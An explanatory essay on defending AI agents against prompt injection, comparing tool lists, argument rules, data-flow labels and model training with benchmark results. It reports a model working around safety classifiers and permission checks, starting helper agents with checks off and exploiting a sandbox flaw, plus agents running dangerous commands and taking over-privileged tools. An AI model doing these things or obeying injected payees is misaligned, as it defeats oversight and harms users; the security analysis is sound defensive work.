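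A developer could apply the same procedure to an agent's tools. For "summarise this bill", the assistant should pass its tests without email, payments or the list of transactions, and fail without file reading. If the same short list of tools is enough for every sample bill, the task is narrow in the tools it needs. If one sample letter needs email and the next needs a payment, the developer knows before release that a short list won't be enough.

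Such a test can still mislead. Shi, Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent with two editing tools that can each do the job. The task still succeeds when one of them is removed, so each looks unnecessary, but it may fail when both are removed. Running the task again without any of the apparently unnecessary tools would reveal this. A failed run also doesn't prove that the missing tool was needed, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time.

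The result also depends on the tests and the samples. If the assistant is supposed to file a copy of each bill but the tests check only the summary, the filing tool will look unnecessary. If 1% of real tasks need a particular tool, a developer who tries 50 random samples has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing none of those tasks.

The developer also can't learn from the test whether a necessary tool is safe to allow. The task "Pay this bill" will fail without the money-sending tool, so the tool stays on the list, and a hijacked assistant can use it to pay the attacker.

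## What can a hijacked model do with permitted tools?

A correct tool list can still fail, mainly because permission to send money does not restrict who receives it. Any list that lets the banking assistant pay a bill also lets a hijacked assistant pay the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of AgentDojo's cases, an attack can be carried out with only the tools the task itself needs. *ToolFence* classed 85 of 609 AgentDojo cases (14%) as within-tool hijackings. The share varies with the job, and in Alhindi's seL4 tests it was higher in banking than in Slack.

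The 17% figure comes from a benchmark whose attacker goals the researchers chose in advance. A real attacker who knows that an assistant pays bills can choose a goal that needs only the payment tool. Nearly every serious attack on such an assistant could use only the tools it is permitted.

### The payee, the message and the recommendation

The simplest way to hijack a permitted tool is to change an argument of the call, such as the payee of a payment. *SOK* (2026), which classifies attacks on agents, calls this argument injection. The agent picks the right tool and has valid credentials, but the attacker controls the arguments. The paper compares it to server-side request forgery, an older attack in which an outsider gets a trusted server to send a request for them.

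An attacker can also change an email's content without changing its recipient. If a user asks the assistant to email an accountant a summary of the month's bills, an injection in one bill could add a link to a fake payment page. In a test by Yu and colleagues, a hijacked travel assistant put the user's passport and card numbers in an email to an address the user had named in the request, so a check on the recipient would have found nothing wrong.

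Researchers don't always count this kind of harm. *CounterSteer* (2026), which describes a defence that adjusts a model's internal activity, counts an attack as successful if the attacker's text reaches the argument the attacker targeted. The paper reports leaks into other legitimate calls separately and doesn't count them as compromises.

Some attacks succeed without any improper tool call. In an example from Debenedetti's team, a user asks for a hotel recommendation, and one listing contains an injection telling the model always to choose that hotel. The agent reads the listings, as the task requires, and recommends the attacker's hotel. An injection that makes the model falsify its summary of a bill works the same way.

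A listing can also mislead the model with false information, such as a pool that doesn't exist. This is misinformation rather than prompt injection, like the false reviews in Jacob and colleagues' shopping test. Training a model to ignore instructions in data does not teach it to doubt such claims.

Ignoring injected instructions doesn't protect a model against false data in a bill. Suppose an attacker adds a sentence to a genuine electricity bill, telling the assistant to pay a different account. A model that ignores the sentence pays the electricity company. But if the attacker replaces the account number printed on the bill, there is no instruction to ignore, and a model that does its job perfectly will pay the attacker.

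### Rules made from the user's request

Developers can restrict the arguments of a call as well as the tool. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give each task a policy made up of rules such as "allow Slack messages if the recipient is alice". Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside text.
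2. Ordinary software compares each tool call with the policy and refuses any call that no rule allows.
3. After a tool returns a result, the language model can propose a new policy. It decides whether to do so without seeing the result, but reads the result when it writes the proposal.
4. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, compares the two policies. If every call the new policy allows was already allowed, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise, it needs approval.

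With GPT-4o as the agent, the first policy alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. Updating the policy lowered the rate to 1.0% when every request for wider permissions was approved automatically, and to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every request. Only 6% of updates involved such a request, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

A rule of this kind can limit payments to a specific payee if the user names one. A request like "Pay this bill" doesn't, so the rule has to leave the payee unspecified. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking setting with the smaller model Gemma 4 26B, and 16 of 288 attacks succeeded. Twelve of them occurred in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the other four in tasks where the user asked for a refund. None of these requests included the recipient's account number.

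Updating the policy after the agent has read the bill may not help. The model that writes the update reads the same bill, so an injection could lead it to allow payments only to the attacker's account. The solver would accept that change without approval, since the new policy allows fewer calls than the old one.

ToolFence addresses part of this problem by also specifying where each sensitive value must come from. A language model that sees only the user's request and reviewed tool descriptions decides whether each argument must match the request or a trusted record, must come from a named source, or can be chosen freely by the agent. For "pay this bill", the payee must appear in the result of the call that read the bill. Ordinary software checks this before each payment and limits how many payments the agent can make. If the agent needs a permission that these rules left out, a second language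 model can grant it.

In ToolFence's example, the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, but the agent also reads an instruction from another source to use a different account. The software blocks the payment because that account number didn't come from the bill. If the attacker plants the number in the bill itself, the payment passes the same check, unless the file-reading tool returns the payee in a separate field that the attacker can't alter.

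Limiting the assistant to one payment doesn't solve this either. AgentDojo's standard attack puts the attacker's task before the user's, so if the payee check accepts the attacker's account, the attacker's payment uses up the limit and the software blocks the user's payment.

The argument checks still provide much of ToolFence's protection. On ASB, a benchmark that includes attacks through an agent's memory as well as through tool results, 45.4% of attacks succeeded against a Llama 3.3 70B agent with no defence, 24.0% with ToolFence but no argument checks, and 5.1% with the full ToolFence. The agent completed about 44% of users' tasks under attack with the checks and 45% without them.

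In a separate test of 285 unauthorised calls, the full set of checks let five through. All five came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The software treats what the user writes as authorisation, so it has no basis for refusing a payment the user was tricked into requesting.

### Rules made from a written policy

Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, takes its rules from an organisation's written policy instead of from each request, so the rule about payees stays the same however the user words the request.

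Software first splits the policy into clauses. A language model then makes five attempts to turn each clause into candidate rules, using a fixed list of conditions. The software checks that each rule can work and keeps those that most of the attempts agree on. While the agent is running, a program checks every tool call against these rules in a few millionths of a second, without calling a language model. The program relies only on the user's messages and the fields of tool results, and ignores anything the agent asserts.

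The check on the rules was necessary. One customer service policy required the agent to authenticate customers at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools needed to authenticate them. When the researchers switched off all the checks, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 for a retailer could not work.

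AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a one-page policy for each setting. Their banking policy allows payments only to recipients the user has named or who already appear in the account's transaction history. In 122 of 288 attacked cases, the agent tried to pay the attacker or to set a password the attacker had chosen, and the software blocked every attempt.

In an adaptive attack, the planted text also claimed that the user had approved the payment and that the payee was already known. This attack failed in all 144 cases. Such claims have no effect on a program that looks the payee up in the transaction history. The researchers designed the attack themselves, so an independent attacker might find something they missed.

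The policy does not stop a hijacked agent from sending money to someone already in the transaction history, which happened in 8 of the 288 cases. When Llama 3.3 70B ran the agent, it happened in 11 of 140 cases. In one of them, an injection ordered several large transfers, and the agent sent $40,000 in four instalments when the user had only asked a question. The attacker gained nothing from these payments, but the user still lost control of the money.

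Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could also become a known counterparty by sending the user an unsolicited payment, which would appear in the transaction history. AgentDojo's attacks can't create new transactions, so the tests did not cover this. A developer could prevent it by treating only people the user has already paid as known counterparties.

The cost of such rules depends heavily on the work. The table shows the results for Gemma without and with NOMOS.

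| Setting | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

Four of the five successful attacks in the travel setting made the agent recommend a particular place in its answer, which needs no tool call. The drops in utility in banking and travel are small enough that they could be due to chance.

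The agent became almost useless on Slack because users there often ask it to act on something it has to find first. A typical request is to summarise an article that a colleague has posted and send the summary to the team. The user hasn't given the article's address, so the software blocks it, just as it would block a link planted by an attacker. Yu and colleagues conclude that such rules reduce an agent's usefulness only slightly when users name the target of an action, but too much to be practical when the agent has to discover it.

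The researchers knew AgentDojo's attacks when they wrote the policies, so the policies may look more effective than a bank's existing policy would be.

### Tracking where each value came from

An ordinary log of an agent's actions doesn't record enough to detect a changed argument in a tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that a log may show that the agent opened a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient or the text came from the page, the user or the model. Some systems therefore label data and keep the labels attached as the agent works.

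CaMeL, which follows the code-then-execute pattern, runs its program in a custom interpreter that tags each value with its source and who may read it. An account number from the bill keeps its tag when the program passes it to the payment tool, and the developer's policy determines whether the tool can accept a payee from that source.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a similar system from Microsoft called FIDES. It gives each piece of data one label for integrity, trusted or untrusted, and another for confidentiality, such as public or secret. If the agent derives a value z from x and y, its label is

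ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ selects the more restrictive label. A payment instruction that combines the user's trusted request with an untrusted account number is therefore untrusted.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the two main policies that FIDES enforces:

- **Trusted action:** The agent can make a consequential call only if it chose the call before untrusted text entered its context. The developer can also require particular arguments to be trusted.
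- **Permitted flow:** The agent can send data out only if every recipient has permission to read it.

To keep its context trusted, the agent hides untrusted text in variables, as in the dual LLM pattern. When it plans a payment to the variable PAYEE, the decision to pay is labelled trusted, but the account number, which comes from a bill, is not. If the developer requires a trusted payee, the software blocks the payment or asks a person to approve it. If only the decision must be trusted, the money goes to whichever account the bill contains, even if the bill is fake, because the labels record only where the number came from.

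The permitted-flow policy stops the agent from sending confidential emails to an outsider, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing content that it is allowed to send. For example, the agent could send the user's manager a false summary of emails that the manager has permission to read.

The next table shows how well each defence can handle each kind of harm. The last row covers false statements, which are not prompt injection.

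| What the attacker changes | Tool list | Rules on arguments | Labels on data | Training the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payee | No protection | Block it if the request or a trusted record gives the right payee | Block it if the policy requires a trusted payee | Makes obedience less likely |
| The body of an email | No protection | Block specific things, such as unfamiliar links | Block leaks to people without permission, but not false statements | Makes obedience less likely |
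| A recommendation or summary | No protection | No protection | Can mark the answer as based on untrusted text | Makes obedience less likely |
| A fact, with no instruction added | No protection | Help only if a trusted record contradicts it | Can mark the fact as untrusted | No protection |

Of the four defences, only training can keep a model from writing a hijacked recommendation, and it works only some of the time. The other three can't block the recommendation because it involves no forbidden tool call. Shi and colleagues state that Progent doesn't cover attacks that influence the agent's choice among valid options or the text it writes.

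### What these defences cost

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues turned off the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES. The security therefore comes from the policies. The hidden variables let the agent do more work without breaking the policies. Under the same policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when they used OpenAI's o1.

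The table below compares four sets of results for defences that check arguments or track data. Each arrow shows the change from no defence.

| Defence | Tested by | Model and setting | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B, banking | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS | Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B, banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
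| ToolFence | *ToolFence* | Qwen3-max, all four | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| CaMeL | *ToolFence* | Qwen3-max, all four | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 43.1% |

Each comparison comes from the developers of one of the systems in it, and their own system did better each time. Progent's loss of 17 points is much larger than the 3 points its developers reported for GPT-4o in an earlier version of their paper. CaMeL's loss also varies with the model. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL's own tests showed losses of between 3 and 32 points across six configurations. In ToolFence's tests, CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent, while ToolFence took 1.6 times as long.

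ToolFence's AgentDojo tests used static attacks, so the zero attack success rate doesn't show that an adaptive attacker would fail. One possible target is ToolFence's language model reviewer. When attackers spread an injection over many records in a long task, 29.4% of attacks on the Qwen3-max agent still succeeded. According to the paper, spreading out the injection can make a malicious step look like a necessary part of the work, so the reviewer approves it.

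Kolluri and colleagues argue that utility comparisons are unfair to systems like CaMeL and FIDES. These systems complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than an undefended agent, but they are tested without human help against an agent that can act freely. In practice, many companies require a person to approve every consequential action by an undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues therefore also count the approvals each agent needs. Even a basic system of labels reduced approvals by up to a third without completing fewer tasks.

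### When the developer can list the payees

A narrow task makes rules on tool arguments much easier to write. Suppose a firm uses an assistant only to pay its 12 regular suppliers. The firm can take their account numbers from signed contracts and store them where the assistant can't change them. The model then reads an invoice and picks a supplier from the list, and ordinary code looks up the account number. An attacker can't add a payee to the list by writing text in an invoice.

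Progent's rules can express such a list by allowing a payment only if the recipient is on it. The developer can write the rule without a language model and test it before anyone uses the assistant.

An attacker could still make the assistant pay the wrong supplier, pay too much or pay twice. The firm can limit these errors by comparing each invoice with its orders and allowing one payment per order. The supplier list also needs protection, because in Alhindi's accounts-payable test the attacker succeeded by getting an agent to change a supplier's account number before the next payment.

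A fixed list helps less with the body of an email. A developer can require a payment reminder to use a template with blanks for the name, date and amount, so an attacker can change little. But if the user wants the assistant to explain a complicated bill to an accountant, the email needs free text that no list can specify in advance.

### When only the bill contains the account number

A household gets bills from plumbers, dentists and others it has never paid before. The correct account number may appear only in the bill, in which case no rule about the tool call can distinguish it from one an attacker planted.

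Suppose the plumber's bill lists the plumber's account, A, and an attacker intercepts the bill and replaces A with the attacker's account, B, changing nothing else. The user's request, the tool, the amount, the source of the payee and the format of the account number are the same in both cases. A rule that depends only on these facts must treat the two bills alike, so it either allows the payment to the attacker or blocks the payment to the plumber.

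In AgentDojo's bill-paying task, the genuine account number appears only in the bill. NOMOS blocked the genuine payment as well as the attacker's, while ToolFence's rule that the payee must come from the bill would allow both.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a rule for distinguishing legitimate use of a document from an attack. A document may supply a value needed for a task the user has authorised, but it may not add a new recipient or action. If the user asks the agent to find a report and send it to Alice, the search results can supply the file's name but can't add a second recipient. A defence based on this rule kept the attack success rate at or below 0.63% in its four main tests. The rule is harder to apply to bills, because a legitimate bill also includes an instruction to send money to a particular account.

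The assistant has to get the missing information from another source. It could look up the plumber in a business register or compare the account number with one the plumber gave when taking the booking. The second source has to be independent of the first, because an attacker who controls the plumber's mailbox could also send an email confirming the account number.

Otherwise, a person has to decide. Kolluri and colleagues distinguish between approving an action and endorsing data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can either approve ten separate actions or read the email once and mark it as trusted. Endorsing the email saves nine interruptions, but the software will also trust any planted instruction the user overlooks. For a bill, endorsing only the account number would be safer than endorsing the whole document.

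*ToolFence* notes that users accept the vast majority of permission requests, which weakens user approval as a protection. If an assistant requests approval only for new payees, a household that makes 120 payments a year and adds three payees would get three requests instead of 120, and might give each one more attention.

The request should show the account number and, if the bank can supply it, the name of the account holder. It shouldn't rely on the assistant's explanation of why the payment is correct, because a hijacked model could have written that explanation. Few people know their plumber's account number, so the user may have to check it by calling the plumber on a phone number that didn't come from the bill.

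## Do the two defences together protect agents with open-ended tasks?

People also want agents for jobs whose tools nobody can list in advance, such as "find out why the website is slow and fix it". A developer can still train such an agent's model to ignore planted instructions, and can remove any tools the agent can do without. The last point of dispute is whether the two defences together are enough to protect an agent whose task isn't narrow.

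When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the company's Boris Cherny said that a well-trained model, combined with software that screens incoming text and checks outgoing actions, brings the success rate of prompt injection down to "~0" (quoted in ClawSouls, *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*). Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. They write that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on what the model reads. They think it may be impossible to build a provable defence on such a component.

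### Why the two rates don't simply multiply

Suppose that a trained model obeys 10% of injections and that a tool list leaves 27% of the attacker's goals reachable, as Alhindi's did when a script carried out every attack. The combined success rate is 2.7%, or 27 in 1,000 attacks, only if the model obeys injections with reachable goals at the same 10% rate.

That is correct only if attackers choose their goals at random. If they always pick a goal they can achieve with the permitted tools, such as a payment, the tool list stops none of the attacks and 100 of the 1,000 succeed. At that 10% rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

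Even 10% may be too low, because it is an average over all goals. The injections that worked best against StruQ fitted the user's task, and goals that need only the task's own tools are likely to fit it better than others. Suppose the model follows 25% of the injections with reachable goals and 4.5% of the rest. The average is still about 10%, but an attacker who pursues only reachable goals succeeds 25% of the time.

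The tool list can still be useful, because it may remove the goals that would do the most harm. Suppose an attacker could either steal $5,000 with the payment tool or falsify a summary, which would cost the user $50. If the model follows the injected instructions 10% of the time, the expected loss per attack is $500 with the payment tool and $5 without it, even though the attacker succeeds just as often. When a developer combines the defences, the most harmful goal the attacker can still achieve therefore matters more than the share of goals the list blocks.

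### When one tool can do almost anything

The banking assistant has had four separate tools so far, so a developer could easily remove one. Suppose it instead works in a browser and uses the bank's website as a person would, with tools for clicking, typing and scrolling. It needs all three to search for an old transaction, and the same three are enough to send money. The developer therefore can't prevent payments by removing a tool without also preventing the search.

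Anthropic notes in a post on prompt injection defences that a browser agent can go to web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Similarly, a coding agent may need the shell, the program that runs typed commands, to test code, but can also use it to delete a folder or upload a password.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a limit works best where the software enforcing it can identify what an action means. A phone's operating system can detect when an app requests a service such as the camera, but software that monitors an agent's clicks receives only screen positions, and a rule about positions may fail as soon as the page layout changes.

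Christodorescu's team describes one remedy, a system called ceLLMate that checks the requests the browser sends to the website. Clicks on "comment" and "delete" look much alike, but they send different requests, so ceLLMate can allow one and refuse the other. It relies on website developers to supply information about their sites.

Somebody still has to work out which requests a task needs. In an example from the same paper, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which requires different permissions. By then the agent may have read text written by strangers, and that text could influence the new permissions unless the software clears the agent's memory first.

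A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can choose its permissions once. An open-ended agent needs a new set of permissions for each request, and Christodorescu and colleagues list predicting those permissions securely as an unsolved research problem.

### Open-ended reading, limited actions

Some agents with open-ended jobs need fewer powers than developers give them. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that investigate faults in cloud services by reading logs, the records that running programs keep. Nobody can say in advance which logs will matter. An attacker can get text into the logs without special access, because programs often record a user's input when it causes an error.

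Shah gave eight models tools for reading logs and running commands, and planted 32 static injections in realistic cloud data. Each model faced each injection five times, for a total of 160 runs per model. The test software intercepted the commands so that they did no damage. In a second version, Shah prompted the agents to report their findings and not to carry out any fixes.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command when told not to fix anything |
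|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that an attack success rate can be misleading. The model never ran the attacker's exact command, and it detected the injection in 72% of runs, but in about a fifth of them it ran a dangerous command of its own. It ran no dangerous commands in 50 runs on logs without an attack, so the planted text probably influenced it.

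Telling the agent not to fix anything worked well for seven of the eight models, at least against these attacks, but Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of runs. Shah recommends removing the tools that make changes, because an agent that can only read logs and look up cloud resources can't give an attacker extra permissions or run an attacker's program, even if it follows the injected instructions. Shah didn't test a read-only agent, but this follows from what its tools can do.

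Read-only access would also help when there is no attack. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of runs on harmless logs, some of which described repairs that engineers had already made. Training against prompt injection might not stop Llama from doing this, because nobody planted the commands.

With read-only tools, the agent can still choose what to search based on what it finds, but an engineer has to make the repair. A hijacked agent could also recommend the attacker's command as the solution, and the engineer might run it. If the agent has to make some changes itself, Shah suggests approving reads automatically, asking a person to approve changes, and blocking shell commands and permission changes. This doesn't suit a coding agent that needs the shell for nearly everything it does.

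### What developers measure now

Companies that sell browser and coding agents can't remove the general tools, so they measure how often the models resist attacks and add further checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, gives detailed figures for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before the one in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Gray Swan's benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public contests, which the firm selected because they worked against many models. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% when the agent operated a graphical interface, 0.3% for coding and zero for agents with ordinary tools. These results fit the view that agents with general-purpose tools are harder to protect, although the scenarios also differ in other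 ways.

With 15 attempts, the best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special safeguards against prompt injection. The comparison came out two days before OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so it doesn't cover OpenAI's newest models.

These scores depend heavily on the set of attacks. Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

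Anthropic also reports a harder test for coding agents. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows results with and without "probes", which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. All the models reasoned in writing before they acted.

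| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% → 2.42% | 31 → 20 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% → 0.39% | 27 → 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% → 0.09% | 7 → 5 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed set of attacks but much worse against the trained attacker. In both tests, Anthropic's filters for cybersecurity and biology redirected some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the figures describe the service customers get rather than how well a single model resists attack.

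The probes show what an extra layer can achieve. For Fable 5.1, they cut successful attempts by 78%, but they cut the number of scenarios the attacker could break by only 42%. A single attempt is much less likely to succeed, but an attacker who can keep trying still succeeds in nearly half the scenarios.

Anthropic considers the test deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the agent they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for attacks on a company's private system but weaker for a product that anyone can buy and practise on. The attacker also had no chance to adjust to the newest models, and might have done better if it had.

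*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, covers long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but these long tasks are closer to what people want from open-ended agents than a short test with one poisoned document is.

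### Whether the layers fail separately

Since August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has used auto mode by default, which replaces permission requests with automatic checks. Probes scan what the agent reads for injections, and a classifier blocks tool calls that seem dangerous. According to Anthropic, the two layers act at different points, so an attack would have to defeat both "independently".

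The classifier replaces the tool list for an agent whose tools can't be listed. Unlike a list, it has to classify each call, and it can be wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a check that refuses 99% of forbidden actions, so attackers can still look for the 1% it allows.

Two such layers protect more when they miss different attacks. In the coding test, 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded despite the probes. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier misses 10% of harmful calls overall. If its errors are independent of the probes' errors, about 0.2% of attempts would succeed against both layers. But attacks that the probes miss may also lead to calls that look harmless. If the classifier misses 60% of the calls from those attacks, about 1.2% of attempts would succeed.

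Results from tests of auto mode differ widely. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. It also reports that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who worked on the paper with Christodorescu, then succeeded about 60–80% of the time with a targeted attack on a small sample. If the firm's 720 runs were independent, the success rate for attacks like the ones it tried is probably below about 0.4%, but this limit does not apply to new kinds of attack.

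A layer can also work well on some types of data and fail on another. When Shah ran commercial detectors on the poisoned cloud data, Microsoft's detector caught 1 of the 32 injections and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same text outside a log. A developer who had tested either detector only on short messages would have expected far more protection than it gave.

Capable models sometimes get around the checks even without an attacker. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, and found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks while trying to finish the user's task. In a few, it started helper agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read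 files it wasn't supposed to reach.

The calculation with 10% and 27% assumed that a tool the developer had removed would stay removed. That assumption is safe for an agent that can only read a bill and write a summary. An agent with a shell may be able to change its own settings or start another program, so software that the shell can't reach has to enforce the limits. OpenAI runs separate tests of whether GPT-6 Astra obeys restrictions and how well it resists prompt injection, which makes sense because a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

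### Training a model to choose weaker tools

Training can also affect which tool an agent chooses when several would work. Suppose a user asks when their next meeting is. The agent could use a tool that reads only the calendar, or one that can also open the user's email and files. Both give the right answer, but a mistaken or hijacked agent could do more damage with the broader tool.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks of this kind. Each task came with three weaker tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could finish it. Some calls to the weaker tools failed for temporary reasons, such as a lost connection. The agent could then retry, switch to another weaker tool or move to a more powerful one. The researchers counted it as a failure if the agent used a more powerful tool within five turns while it still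 had a weaker one to try.

Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models were more likely to take administrator rights or skip a safety check than to use a tool that affected more people or systems than necessary. Llama used unnecessary authority in 72.7% of the tasks that offered it, and unnecessarily wide scope in 28.3%.

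GPT-5.2 chose powerful tools much more often after weaker ones failed. It chose one straight away in only 5 of the 544 tasks, in another 13 after one weak tool had failed, and in 35 more after two had failed, although a third weak tool was still available. Tool failures are common in open-ended work, so a test in which every tool works the first time would miss most of this behaviour.

Ordinary safety training did not reliably teach models to choose weaker tools. Prompt instructions helped, but less once tools began to fail. Yang and colleagues then trained models to use a stronger tool only when a weaker one was not enough. The training greatly reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools and left the models' general abilities largely intact.

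The main tests had no attacker, so they show only what agents do by accident. A model trained this way still has the powerful tool, and an injection can get the model to use it by giving a reason why the weaker one won't be enough. Removing the powerful tool prevents this, but the agent then can't finish a task that turns out to need it.

A developer can combine the two defences by keeping the powerful tools but having software require the user's approval before the agent calls one. Fine-tuning then reduces the number of approval requests, and the software ensures that even a hijacked model needs approval. Under this rule, GPT-5.2 would have made an unnecessary request in about one in ten of the tasks in these tests, and Qwen3-8B in about two in three.
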